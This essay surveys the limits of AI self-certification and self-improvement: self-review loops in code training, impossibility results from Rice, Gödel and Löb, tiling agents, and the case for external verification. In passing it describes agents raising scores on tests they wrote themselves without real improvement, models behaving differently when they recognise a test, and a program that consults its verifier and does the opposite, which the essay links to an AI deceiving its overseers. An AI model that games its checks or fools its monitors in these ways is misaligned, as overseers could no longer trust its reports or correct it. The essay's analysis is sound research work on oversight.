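# How the limits of AI self-certification and self-improvement change with capability, and the case for external verification

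## What it means for an AI system to certify itself

An AI system certifies itself when somebody accepts a claim about the system because the system has judged it true. The claim may be as small as "this program is correct" or as large as "this model is safe to release". External verification means checking such a claim with evidence, a checker or an institution that the system does not supply or control. Developers have practical reasons to prefer self-certification. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that human labelling is expensive, and that a developer whose model is already at the frontier has no stronger model to ask. It is unclear how far anyone can trust self-certification, and whether it gets better or worse as systems become more capable.

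Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, built a small self-certifying system. A language model trained on code wrote 20,000 programs, then scored each one by how strongly it leaned towards the verdict "good" over "bad". The researchers kept the top quarter, trained the model on those 5,000 programs, and repeated the cycle for five rounds.

The model that produces an answer is the generator, and the model or procedure that judges the answer is the verifier. Here one model did both jobs, which is called self-verification. The self-improvement loop consists of generating answers, verifying them and training on those that pass, though improvement isn't guaranteed. According to *Mind the Gap*, the loop needs answers that vary in quality, a verifier whose scores carry information about that quality, and training that transfers the quality of the filtered answers to the new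 model.

The verifier was what failed in the coding experiment. For comparison, the researchers ran the same loop with a Python compiler as the gate. By the fifth round, on a model called Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, 89.8% of the programs that the compiler let through would execute. Of the programs that the model itself let through, 32.0% would, and with no review at all the figure was 33.4%. In the clearest case the model's acceptance scores rose while its correctness on benchmarks fell, a state that the authors call a rubber stamp. The algebra is short. If the model writes program c for task x with probability p(c|x), and the reviewer accepts it with probability r(x,c), the accepted programs follow the distribution

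q(c|x) = p(c|x) · r(x,c) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. Once the reviewer gives the same r to everything the model is likely to write, r cancels and q equals p. The review then has no effect on training.

The experiment is weaker evidence for outside checking than these figures suggest. The models were small (1.1 to 7 billion parameters), and every version of the loop, including the one with the compiler, ended below its starting point. On HumanEval+, a standard set of programming problems, self-review finished highest for three of the four models. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B fell from 37.2% to 12.2% with self-review, to 9.8% with the compiler and to 4.3% with neither. On MBPP+, another problem set, the same model did better with the compiler than with self-review (12.7% against 7.1%), but self-review beat the compiler for two of the other three models. A compiler checks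 that a program is well formed, not whether it solves the problem. *ZeroCoder* (2026) describes a contrary case, a method that improves code generation using tests written by the model, without ground-truth labels (records of the correct answer that come from somewhere other than the model). According to the paper, though, self-written tests often let wrong programs pass. The method also still includes a partial outside check, since running a program against a test gives a result that the model's judgment cannot change.

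### One answer, all behaviour, the next version

In the coding loop, the model certified programs one at a time, but nobody certified the retrained model, which got worse. Certifying individual programs is easily confused with certifying a model, but the two differ greatly in difficulty.

A single answer can often come with evidence that it is correct. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no fixed formal verifier can certify every policy-compliant case above a certain complexity (roughly, the length of the shortest program that produces the case). The paper recommends attaching a certificate to each case, because its result does not rule this out.

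"This model never writes code that deletes a user's files" is a different kind of claim, because it covers every prompt anyone might send. It describes a behavioural property (logicians say extensional), which depends only on what the program does and not on how it is written. The number of lines in a program is not a behavioural property, and anyone can count them. The barrier to certifying behavioural properties does not rule out every case. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues for strong impossibility results, but it allows that a verifier can in principle settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though the computation may be hopelessly long.

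Self-modification is a change that a system makes to its own code, weights or training, or to those of its successor, and it raises the question of whether the system can certify the next version. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) treats the certifier as a function V(p,q) that takes the current agent p and a proposed replacement q and returns 1 if the replacement may go ahead. The certifier is sound if it never approves a change that is not an improvement, and complete if it approves every change that is. For agents expressive enough to refer to themselves, no computable certifier that always returns an answer can be both sound and complete. Soundness alone is possible, since a certifier that rejects every change is sound. Gumbau Mezquita adds that no algorithm can determine in general, from a system's present certificate, whether the certified property will survive the next modification.

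In practice, a self-modifying agent tends to rely on tests, often ones it wrote. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) compares agents' scores on such tests with their scores on an evaluation hidden from them, and reports that agents can raise their scores on the tests without improving the policy they deploy.

### Three claims and where they come from

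Three claims often appear together in this literature. The incompleteness claim is that a system cannot certify some of its own properties. The capability claim is that certified coverage, the set or share of true claims that a procedure can establish, shrinks as capability rises. The necessity claim is that external verification is therefore required. Spivack asserts all three in *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself*, an essay on his own website, based on a theorem related to Turing's proof about the halting problem.

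A theorem that applies equally to every system above some threshold of expressive power gives no reason to expect a system far above the threshold to do worse than one just over it. Spivack writes that the barrier becomes "tighter, not looser" with capability because more capable systems have a richer self-referential structure, but this is his interpretation of the theorem, not part of it. His companion essay, *Scaling Doesn't Fix the Self-Model Problem*, makes the more modest claim that scaling moves a system's blind spot without eliminating it. Even if a blind spot always remains, the amount a system can verify about itself could still grow every year.

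The necessity claim needs an extra premise too. If the obstacle is one of computability, an outside program faces it as well. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor able to audit a general system must itself be general, so it inherits the problem, as does the supervisor's own supervisor. Spivack, by contrast, holds that his theorem places no limit on external verification. Even if Gumbau Mezquita is right, an incomplete outside check can be useful if it catches something that the inside check misses. Spivack argues that evaluators with different coverage can certify more together, while evaluators who all catch the same problems add nothing to one another. This supports using diverse evaluators, but it doesn't settle whether the diversity has to come from outside the system.

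The capability claim goes back at least to Yampolskiy's *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016). He borrowed from earlier writers on mathematical proof the idea of a conjugate pair, two things that trade off against each other, such as the position and momentum of a particle. He proposed that capability and control form such a pair for intelligent agents, and wrote that a more capable entity is less likely to be "predictable, controllable, or verifiable". He gave no derivation and no measure of either quantity. Most of the paper is about a different problem, the regress of verifiers. Whatever checks a proof must itself be checked, so confidence can grow but never reach certainty. He notes that a self-verifier is often suggested as a way to stop the regress, but that an error inside it could lead it to report that it is correct. The regress applies equally to a pocket calculator and a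 superintelligence, so it doesn't support a trade-off between capability and verifiability.

By 2026 the pairing had returned in several forms. Gumbau Mezquita presents it as a tension between safety certification and generality, because only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can hold a lasting certificate. In *Position: Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem depends on the kind of capability. Facts can be traced to documents, but the judgement and intuition that make models valuable have no source to check, and a model checking its own answers measures its internal states rather than the truth. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain compared two models on competition mathematics and found that the one better at producing correct answers lost more of them when it had to pick its own best attempt. These claims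 concern different quantities, so evidence for one may not support the others.

### Four ways to certify less

Suppose that two systems check their own answers. The figures below are invented.

| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Answers produced | 100 (60 true, 40 false) | 1,000 (900 true, 100 false) |
| True answers that its check accepts | 45 | 630 |
| Share of true answers accepted | 75% | 70% |
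| Share of false answers rejected | 80% | 50% |
| Price of one check | $1 | $3 |
| Checking cost per true answer accepted | $2.22 | $4.76 |
| False answers among those accepted | 15% | 7% |

The stronger system certifies fourteen times as many claims, but a slightly smaller share of its claims. Its true negative rate, the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejects, is much lower, and each certified answer costs more than twice as much. Yet someone who acts only on accepted answers is better off with the stronger system, because it made fewer mistakes to begin with. For this pair, "more capable systems certify less" is false if it refers to the number of claims certified, and true if it refers to the share certified, the true negative rate or the cost per certified answer. The statement doesn't show which system to trust.

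In real experiments, too, the trend depends on how the benefit of self-checking is measured. *Mind the Gap* reports that, with some verification methods, the benefit relative to the room left for improvement grew steadily with the computation used to train the model, but the absolute benefit showed no such trend. A generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, and its remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle.

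*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that a task is safe to automate only when the cost of doing it by machine and the cost of checking the result both fall below set limits. Problems arise when the ability to produce something exceeds the ability to check it, and the paper's examples are the complex debt securities sold before the 2008 crash and the drug thalidomide. Protein folding and mathematical proof are safer because people can check a result without understanding how the machine reached it. On this reading, the capability claim is a forecast about these two costs, which could well go in opposite directions in mathematics and medicine.

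### Two opposite gaps

Much of the experimental evidence is reported as a "generation-verification gap", a term researchers use for two different quantities. *Mind the Gap* uses it for the accuracy gained when a verifier's judgement filters the answers, so a larger gap is better. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses the term in much the same way. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) use it for the difference between how often a correct answer appears among a model's samples and how often the verifier picks one, so a smaller gap is better.

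From here on, "generation-verification gap" means only the accuracy gained by filtering. The "selection gap" is the loss, measured as how much more often a model's samples include a correct answer than the model picks one.

Jain's figures show both gaps. He gave models 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers, and sampled eight attempts at each. GPT-5.4-mini had a correct answer among its eight on 54.7% of the problems and picked a correct one on 41.9%, a selection gap of 12.8 points. Jain also reports that the model recovered 36% of its "sampling headroom". If headroom means the difference between single-attempt accuracy and 54.7%, then single-attempt accuracy was about 35% and self-checking added about seven points. The same run therefore counts as a success for self-verification under one definition and a failure under the other. Both gaps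 can also widen together if a better generator finds correct answers to more problems but its verifier picks out only some of them.

### What makes a check external

"External" can mean at least four things. The weakest is a second model with different weights. Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined many such verifiers, none of them reliable alone, and raised a mid-sized model's accuracy well above that of its first attempts. Their statistical method commonly assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent given the true answer, which is doubtful for models trained on much the same text. A second model can also make results worse. In Jain's experiment, a stronger model from another family raised correct selections by 3.5 percentage points and a weaker one lowered them by 2.3, though these differences amount to only three and two problems out of 86.

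Ground-truth labels are external in a stronger sense, because they don't depend on any model's judgment. They also expose poor calibration, a mismatch between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that models' 99% confidence intervals contained the true value only 65% of the time. But labels may not exist for new or open-ended work. A formal proof checker such as Lean needs no labels and accepts only valid proofs, but someone must first translate the argument into its language, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues note is not possible for every proof.

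The remaining sense is institutional. The verifier is a regulator, auditor or rival who gains nothing from a favourable verdict. Verification can be independent in this sense but not in the others, or the reverse. When a developer runs Lean on its own model's proofs, the checker is external to the model, but no outside institution is involved. An auditor who reads only the developer's test results has separate interests but still relies on the developer's evidence. Even an auditor who runs new tests sees only tested behaviour, which may be unrepresentative if the model recognises that it is being tested (known as evaluation awareness).

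Self-review can sometimes replace external review, and Song, Cai and Zhao prove a condition for this. If the model's acceptance probabilities never differ from a fixed external reviewer's by more than ε, and that reviewer always accepts at least a share z₀ of what the model writes, then (for ε below z₀) the distributions of programs the two accept differ by at most 2ε/z₀. But ε is measured against the external reviewer's verdicts, so someone must keep collecting at least some of them to know that ε is still small, especially when each round of training changes the model.

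## Proofs that no system can certify everything about itself

The incompleteness claim has firmer support than the other two because it rests on mathematical proof. Kurt Gödel published his incompleteness theorems in 1931, Alan Turing proved the halting problem undecidable a few years later, and Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result in 1953. Recent papers apply these methods to AI but reach different conclusions about what they imply for more capable systems.

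### The diagonal argument

Take the behavioural property "this program never deletes a user's files". Suppose someone has written a verifier, V, that accepts the code of any program, always finishes, and returns "safe" if the program has the property and "unsafe" if it doesn't. Now write a program D that works as follows:

1. D makes a copy of its own code.
2. D runs V on the copy.
3. If V returns "safe", D deletes the user's files. If V returns "unsafe", D prints a greeting and stops.

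If V returns "safe", D deletes files, so V is wrong. If V returns "unsafe", D only prints a greeting, so V is wrong. Because V has to return one of the two verdicts, no such V can exist.

Anyone can write a program that reproduces its own text, so a proof can use a program that copies its own code. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same construction for AI. Its adversarial model runs the verifier on the model's own code and gives a misaligned output if the verdict is "aligned".

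A more cautious verifier avoids the contradiction. Suppose V can also return "don't know" or run forever on hard cases, but never returns "safe" for an unsafe program. Suppose also that D deletes files only when V returns "safe" for it. V cannot return "safe" for D, because D would then delete files and make the verdict false. So D never deletes anything, which makes it a safe program that V fails to certify.

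### Rice's theorem and Gödel's second theorem

Rice's theorem extends the result from deleting files to nearly everything one might want to know about a program's behaviour. Suppose all programs are numbered, and φₓ is the function that program x computes. This function may be partial, meaning the program never produces an answer for some inputs. Let P be any set that contains at least one of these functions but not all of them. Then no program that always finishes can take an arbitrary x and correctly report whether φₓ belongs to P.

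The proof turns a verifier for P into a solution of the halting problem. For any program M and input i, we can write a new program that first runs M on i and then behaves like some program known to have P. The new program has P if M stops on i. Otherwise it never outputs anything, so it computes the empty function. Provided that the empty function lacks P (if it has P, the same argument works with the opposite property), a verifier for P would reveal whether M stops on i. Turing proved that no program can do this for every M and i.

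Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent formal system F that contains Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) and whose theorems a program can list. It shows that F cannot prove Con(F), the statement that F never leads to a contradiction.

Suppose the cautious verifier V searches for proofs in F that a program is safe. If F proved D safe, V would find the proof and D would delete the user's files. F could prove that too, since it can prove the result of any finite computation, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, there is no such proof and D is safe. If F could prove its own consistency, this same argument could be carried out in F to prove D safe, and D would then delete the files. Someone who trusts F can conclude that D is safe, but a verifier limited to proofs in F cannot.

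Gumbau Mezquita treats the two theorems as complementary, with Rice's ruling out a general procedure for deciding how systems behave and Gödel's ruling out the alternative of choosing one formal framework in advance and proving everything in it.

### Spivack's theorems and his commentary

The central result of *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself* applies the diagonal argument to a system that examines itself. Spivack calls a system diagonal-capable if it can represent its own computations and encode questions about them. He proves that no such system can contain a procedure that always finishes and correctly decides a non-trivial behavioural property on every input. A companion theorem shows that no agent has a procedure that correctly judges, for every possible change to itself, whether the change is good. Spivack's *Closure Without Exhaustion* presents closely related older results, namely the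 theorems of Gödel and Turing and Löb's theorem on what a system can conclude from its own provability, as instances of a single fixed-point theorem.

Spivack has formalised the proofs in Lean. According to its abstract, the self-improvement library has no custom axioms and no use of "sorry", the placeholder that Lean accepts for a missing proof. This is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the definitions, but Lean cannot check whether the definitions describe a language model, a limit stated in the abstract. The self-improvement theorem depends on diagonal capability and on what Spivack calls anti-decider closure (roughly, whatever can run a decision procedure can also run its opposite). The results about groups of agents use premises from another of his papers. He publishes on his own website and on Zenodo, an open archive that does not referee submissions, where his *Explanatory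 Companion Note to Paper 30* is available. The lack of refereeing matters little for the central theorem, which is very close to Turing's, but it matters more for his interpretation of the theorem.

His commentary claims much more than the theorems prove. The theorem rules out only a procedure that is right in every case, so it doesn't support his claim that self-reported alignment is not evidence of alignment. A procedure that errs on a few contrived programs could still provide excellent evidence about ordinary ones. The formal result also treats diagonal capability as a yes-or-no condition, so it can't support his remark that the barrier tightens with capability.

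The diversity theorem is a simple result about a finite list of claims and a set of verification procedures, each of which certifies some of them. If one procedure certifies claims 1 to 6 and another certifies claims 4 to 8, together they certify eight claims, more than either does alone. A second procedure that certified only claims 1 to 6, or only claims 1 to 3, would add nothing to the first, so different coverage isn't always enough. The result doesn't depend on who runs the procedures. A model that runs a type checker and a set of unit tests on its own code has two procedures with different coverage. Spivack nonetheless describes the result as showing that improvement requires diverse external evaluators. The theorem also assumes that procedures never certify anything false. If they can, accepting every claim that any of them certifies combines their mistakes as well as their coverage.

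### Every program and one program

No verifier is right about every program, but for any particular program, some verifier is right. Either the verifier that always prints "safe" or the one that always prints "unsafe" gives the correct answer. The difficulty is knowing which, and often someone can prove it. For example, it takes only a few lines to prove that a program that adds two numbers and stops deletes no files.

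Melo and colleagues build on this by starting with a few components proven to have the desired property and combining them through operations that preserve it. Every system built this way also has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems. They conclude that developers should build alignment into the architecture rather than look for a test that works on arbitrary models. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the verifier only needs to check how a system was built. The hard part is finding useful components that have been proven to have the property, and the paper doesn't supply any for a modern language model.

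The program that defeats V is also peculiar because it consults its certifier and then does the opposite of the verdict. An AI system might conceivably behave like that, especially if it were trying to deceive its overseers. But an incomplete verifier could still settle every question its owner asks, and the theorems don't estimate how often real systems fall among the cases a good verifier misses.

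### Coverage can grow while a remainder persists

The capability claim needs certified coverage to shrink, and logic offers a clear case of the reverse. Let F₀ be a formal system that proves only true statements, and strengthen it repeatedly by adding the consistency of the previous system as an axiom:

Fₙ₊₁ = Fₙ + Con(Fₙ).

Each system in the sequence proves everything its predecessor proved, and also proves that its predecessor is consistent. None can prove its own consistency, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to every one of them.

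Turing studied such sequences in 1939, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. He continued the sequence beyond all the finite steps and considered statements that a mechanically checkable property holds for all whole numbers. He showed that, with suitable choices along the way, every true statement of this type becomes provable somewhere in the sequence. Solomon Feferman later extended this to every true statement of arithmetic by using a stronger principle than consistency. Neither result produces a machine that can prove every true statement, because no mechanical test can always identify the valid ways to continue the sequence. The limit on any one system still allows unlimited growth across a series of systems.

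The theorem behind *Scaling Doesn’t Fix the Self-Model Problem* is similar. It represents a self-model as a function s(a,b), which can be pictured as a table with a row for each description a and a column for each input b. If a function f changes every value it is given, then applying f to the diagonal entries s(a,a) produces a function d(a) = f(s(a,a)) that cannot be a row of the table. If d were row e, its entry in column e would have to equal both s(e,e) and f(s(e,e)), which is impossible because f changes s(e,e).

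A table with two rows shows this. If the rows are (yes, no) and (no, no), the diagonal is (yes, no), and flipping it gives (no, yes), which is not in the table. A table with a billion rows also lacks its own flipped diagonal. However, the larger table may well contain the row that the smaller one lacked, and the theorem doesn't measure how much else either table leaves out. Spivack accepts this in *Representational Incompleteness*, writing that "certifiable fragments can be widened".

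Relative capability does matter in one respect, because D has to run V and so, on a real computer, needs at least as much memory and time as V. Melo and colleagues point out that checking a finite computer takes a much larger one, which would need a still larger one to check it. A verifier with enough of an advantage can in principle trace a smaller system through every state it can reach, and the smaller system lacks the resources to predict the verdict and do the opposite. No system has this advantage over itself. This is probably the best case for a separate verifier that the diagonal argument offers, but it requires a verifier more powerful than the system being checked, which a developer at the frontier doesn't have. The verifier's advantage also disappears if the systems keep growing and the verifier doesn't, though it may last if both grow together.

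### Complexity and cost

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, from April 2026, comes nearer to a claim about scale. It encodes a situation, an AI system's action and a policy as a single string x. P(x) means that the action complies with the policy, and K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. The verifier is a formal theory T that proves only true statements. The theorem is that, for all sufficiently large n, T cannot prove any statement of the form

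P(x) and K(x) > n.

Suppose T proved, for n = 1,000,000, that some string x has no description shorter than n bits. A short program could list T's proofs, stop at the first one of this form, and print the x it mentions. That program is a description of x, and it needs a constant c_T bits to describe T and about 20 bits to describe n. Unless c_T is close to a million, x therefore has a description far shorter than a million bits, and T has proved a false statement.

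The paper's corollary about certifying all complex compliant cases does not follow. Suppose the policy is a speed limit of 50 km/h, the situation is a car's full sensor record, and the action is driving at 40 km/h. T can prove that 40 is below 50 however complex the sensor record is. T cannot prove that the case is complex, but no regulator needs to know that. Some policies do have compliant cases that T cannot certify, but this is due to the policy, not the complexity of the case.

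Even without this gap, the result would not establish the capability claim. The threshold depends on c_T, so a theory with more information in its axioms can have a higher threshold. At most, the corollary would describe systems outgrowing a fixed verifier, whether internal or external.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) links the difficulty of verifying a system to its expressiveness. The main proof concerns a system that can compute any yes-or-no function of m input bits. Given a logical formula with m variables, one can build a policy that acts safely on the inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on the rest. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every input. Deciding whether it is true for every input is coNP-complete. If the answer is no, a single counterexample proves it quickly, but no known method confirms every yes without the work growing unmanageably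 as m rises. Trying all inputs takes 2ᵐ checks, so each additional bit doubles the work.

Verifying perfect safety in the worst case does, then, take more computation as systems become more expressive, and this applies to every verifier, including external ones. For practical tolerances, such as one failure in a billion, the proof covers only small systems, although Yao claims that the barrier holds for any sufficiently complex system. A formula with m input bits that fails at all fails on at least one of its 2ᵐ inputs, so the argument works only for tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ, and that limit falls as m rises. At 29 bits the proof covers a tolerance of one in a billion, but a computer can try all of the roughly 537 million inputs. From 30 bits upwards, the tolerance is above the limit and the proof no longer applies.

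The preprint has a separate argument that tolerances will shrink, because more capable systems can do more damage and society will accept less risk from them. This assumption about society is plausible, but the proof would stay relevant only if the acceptable failure rate fell by about half for every added bit of input.

Yao anticipates the objection that worst cases are rare, and replies that a capable optimiser seeks out edge cases, which makes rare inputs more likely. But the hardness result is about the policies a verifier might have to judge, not the inputs those policies receive, and ordinary training doesn't select policies for being hard to judge. The result would matter more for a system that deliberately disguised itself.

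The preprint has a flawed proof of another theorem, which states that robustly safe neural networks make up a set of zero volume among all possible networks. The proof assumes that the margin of safety changes continuously with a network's weights. But under that assumption, a network with a positive margin stays safe under any small enough change to its weights, so the safe networks around it fill some volume. In the preprint's own simulation, a small but nonzero share (0.372%) of 50,000 random linear policies met a hazard threshold of 0.01.

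### Placing the verifier outside

In October 2026 Li and colleagues gave a proof applying the computability limit directly to external verification. They describe a family of systems that each pursue an assigned goal while simulating another program one instruction at a time. If the simulated program ever stops, the system permanently switches to a different goal. The system keeps its original goal forever exactly when the simulated program never stops, so a verifier that could always tell which systems keep their goals would solve the halting problem.

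A corollary concerns verifiers outside the system. If the verifiers and the way they coordinate are computable, a single program can simulate them all, however many there are, and that program still can't solve the halting problem. The theorem in *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself* is worded only for internal procedures, but an outside program that must answer the same question about the same class of systems faces the same obstacle.

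The corollary does not cover several cases that matter in practice. It applies only to an unbounded future, so a verifier can still check any fixed horizon, such as the next million steps, by running the simulation. It also does not apply to procedures that may decline to answer, restricted classes of systems, or controllers that change what a system does next.

Li and colleagues make a better case for outside help, which is that a system's own records can lack the information needed to check its actions. Suppose a coding agent is told to update service A, which it reaches through an alias. The alias might lead to A or, because of a setting the agent cannot see, to service B. The agent's inputs, actions and logs are identical in both cases, so a monitor that reads only those records must give the same verdict in both, and that verdict is wrong in one of them. Adding more monitors that read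 the same records does not help, but an authenticated identifier for the service resolves the problem.

This argument supports the necessity claim more directly than the computability theorems do, because the missing fact lies outside the record. However, it applies only if two such runs are possible in the deployment at hand, which someone has to show. It also doesn't depend on capability, since it applies equally to a thermostat with a misplaced sensor.

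Capability does enter the paper's model of how often to check, and there it helps. If each unit of work is correct with probability at least p, given that the earlier units were, then a stretch of L units is entirely correct with probability at least pᴸ. To keep this figure above a target τ, the checks can be at most

L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

units apart. With a target of 0.5, that is 13 units when p is 0.95 and 68 when p is 0.99. As p approaches 1 the permitted spacing grows without limit, so a more reliable system needs fewer checks for the same work. Somebody still has to measure p against a standard that the system doesn't control.

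The paper's title refers to human judgment, which Li and colleagues think can't be eliminated. They argue that setting or revising a system's goals requires a person or institution with the authority to do so, who may be acting on behalf of those the system serves. They don't derive this from the halting argument. An oracle that could certify a system completely would have to do something no computer can, and they say any claim that people can do it needs its own argument.

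### Restricting systems to ones that halt

Melo and colleagues propose that developers avoid this problem by not building programs that may run forever. A feed-forward neural network performs a fixed amount of computation for each input and then stops. If its input has L bits, a verifier can try all 2ᴸ inputs and check each output against a judge, a program that returns true or false for any pair of input and output. Whether every output passes the judge is therefore decidable, but checking them all is impractical, since a prompt of 100 characters at eight bits each allows about 10²⁴⁰ possibilities.

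Despite the paper's title, a guarantee that a program halts isn't enough to make its other properties decidable. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs some other program for n steps, and outputs 1 if that program has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. It halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever outputs 1 means deciding whether the other program ever stops, which no algorithm can do for every program. The neural network is decidable because its input and running time are limited in advance, which leaves only finitely many cases to check.

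Their less demanding alternative is to run the judge on each output as it is produced and replace any that fails with a harmless default. This gives a guarantee without examining the model. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and they admit that writing the judge is the main difficulty.

Agents are harder to certify. The preprint version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), describes how a language model that always stops can become part of a system that may never stop once a programmer puts it in a loop. A judge that approves single outputs gives no assurance about the whole run. The preprint proposes a global counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. It suggests keeping the number of final states to around 32 so that human specialists can study each one, and notes that a system can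 halt reliably and still be misaligned.

Gumbau Mezquita replies that this restriction doesn't remove the problem. Checking one finite system is decidable, but by a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot, no algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds across all finite configurations, and a self-modifying system might turn into any of them. The reply holds if a developer wants one certificate to cover machines of every size. It is weaker if memory is also capped, because a system with fixed memory can reach only finitely many configurations, however it rewrites itself. His other objection, that checking even one finite system can take an infeasible amount of computation, still applies.

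The restriction limits what the system can do. Melo and colleagues suggest penalising a system for running past its allotted time, and accept that this would reduce its capabilities.

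## What a system can prove about its own successors

Melo and colleagues' guarantees apply to systems whose code stays fixed. A system that rewrites itself also has to judge the new version before handing over to it, and the strictest rule it could follow is to require a proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied that rule in a 2013 paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. According to the post announcing the paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the name "tiling" refers to each agent approving the construction of a very similar agent, which makes a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor.

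An agent in this setting reasons in a formal system F. It takes an action only after proving in F that the action serves its goal. Building a replacement is one action that requires such a proof. The replacement follows the same rule, so it will act on whatever it proves.

The agent can't check each of the replacement's future actions before approving it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that an agent inside the world it models can only use models small enough to fit in that world. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, MIRI, 2015) notes that an agent able to predict everything a smarter successor would do would already be as smart as the successor. The agent therefore has to argue in general terms that the replacement does only what it has proved good, and that what it proves is true. The second premise is the difficult one to establish.

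### Löb's theorem

Write □φ for the statement "F proves φ". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed, for any F that contains Peano arithmetic and whose theorems a program can list:

if F proves □φ → φ, then F proves φ.

In other words, F can vouch for its own proofs of φ only when it can prove φ anyway.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose F proves □φ → φ, and let F′ be F with "not φ" as an extra axiom. F′ proves that F does not prove φ, since otherwise φ would hold, contradicting the new axiom. F′ also proves that if F does not prove φ, then adding "not φ" to F leads to no contradiction. F′ therefore proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system can do. Since adding "not φ" to F produces a contradiction, F proves φ.

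Now let φ be "action b is good". To trust a replacement that also uses F, the agent must prove in F that if F proves b good, then b is good. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for actions it can already prove good, so it can't delegate a decision it hasn't in effect made. It also can't prove the conditional for every action. Suppose one possible action is to delete the only copy of a user's files, and F proves this action is not good. If F also proved the conditional for this action, then by Löb's theorem it would prove the action good, and so would be inconsistent.

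*Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (Halbach 2026) gives a short derivation of the general failure. Let γ be a sentence that F proves equivalent to "F does not prove γ", and let □γ mean "F proves γ". If F proves □γ → γ, then F proves that □γ implies both γ and its negation, so F proves "not □γ". That is equivalent to γ, so F proves γ. F can also prove that it proves γ, so it proves □γ, which contradicts "not □γ".

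### A weaker system in each generation

An agent can still trust a replacement that uses a weaker system. Let F₀ be Peano arithmetic. F₁ adds to F₀ every statement of the form "if F₀ proves φ, then φ", and F₂ extends F₁ in the same way.

Agent A reasons in F₂ and wants to build B, which will reason in F₁. A can approve B because A knows that B acts only on what F₁ proves, and A's axioms include the statement that whatever F₁ proves is true. B later builds C, which reasons in F₀, after approving it by the same argument. A doesn't need to examine C, because building C is an action that B has proved good.

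C can't approve a copy of itself. It could approve a still weaker successor, since Peano arithmetic can prove the consistency of some of its own fragments. But each successor would be logically weaker than the one before, which is the reverse of self-improvement, at least in logical terms. A can prove that F₁ is consistent, but B can't, and C can't even prove that F₀ is consistent.

The loss occurs even when the change looks harmless. An agent might have a suggester that proposes actions and a verifier that allows only those with a proof in F. Suppose someone offers the agent a faster suggester and leaves the verifier unchanged. A person who trusts F can see that the new agent is as safe as the old one, but the old agent, reasoning in F, can't prove this because its argument would have to rely on the truth of whatever the verifier accepts.

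### What the proposed solutions cost

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's main device adds to the agent's system a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. When a child using the same system proves a statement about κ, the parent may conclude the same statement about κ − 1. Parent and child can then share a system, because neither has to assert that its own proofs are true exactly as stated. But each handover lowers κ by one, so an agent can show only that its goal will be met for some unspecified finite number of steps.

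Another option is to assume more at the start. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" into HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic. They assumed the existence of a large cardinal, a set so big that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove it exists. This let them construct, inside the logic, a model in which all its theorems are true. The result is working, machine-checked software, and assuming an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals extends the method to systems that replace themselves. The method doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because the principle covers only proofs made without the extra assumption. However, someone has to accept the cardinals without proof.

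Too much self-trust causes a different failure, which Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button eventually, but the day doesn't matter. On Monday it reasons that Tuesday's version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. If the agent trusts such proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it doesn't press it on Monday. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed. Formal systems that avoid this error tend to be limited by Löb's theorem again and block rewrites that are plainly safe.

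Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced proof with probability in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They showed that there is a coherent way to assign probabilities P to sentences, including sentences about P itself, such that

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

The system is thus certain of its own probabilities to any finite precision, though it may not know them exactly. This imprecision lets it handle paradoxical sentences without contradiction. Suppose a sentence L is equivalent to "P(L) is less than one half". If P(L) were below one half, the system would be certain of that and therefore of L, so P(L) would be 1. If P(L) were above one half, the same reasoning would make it 0. So P(L) is exactly one half, and the system can't tell whether P(L) is slightly below that.

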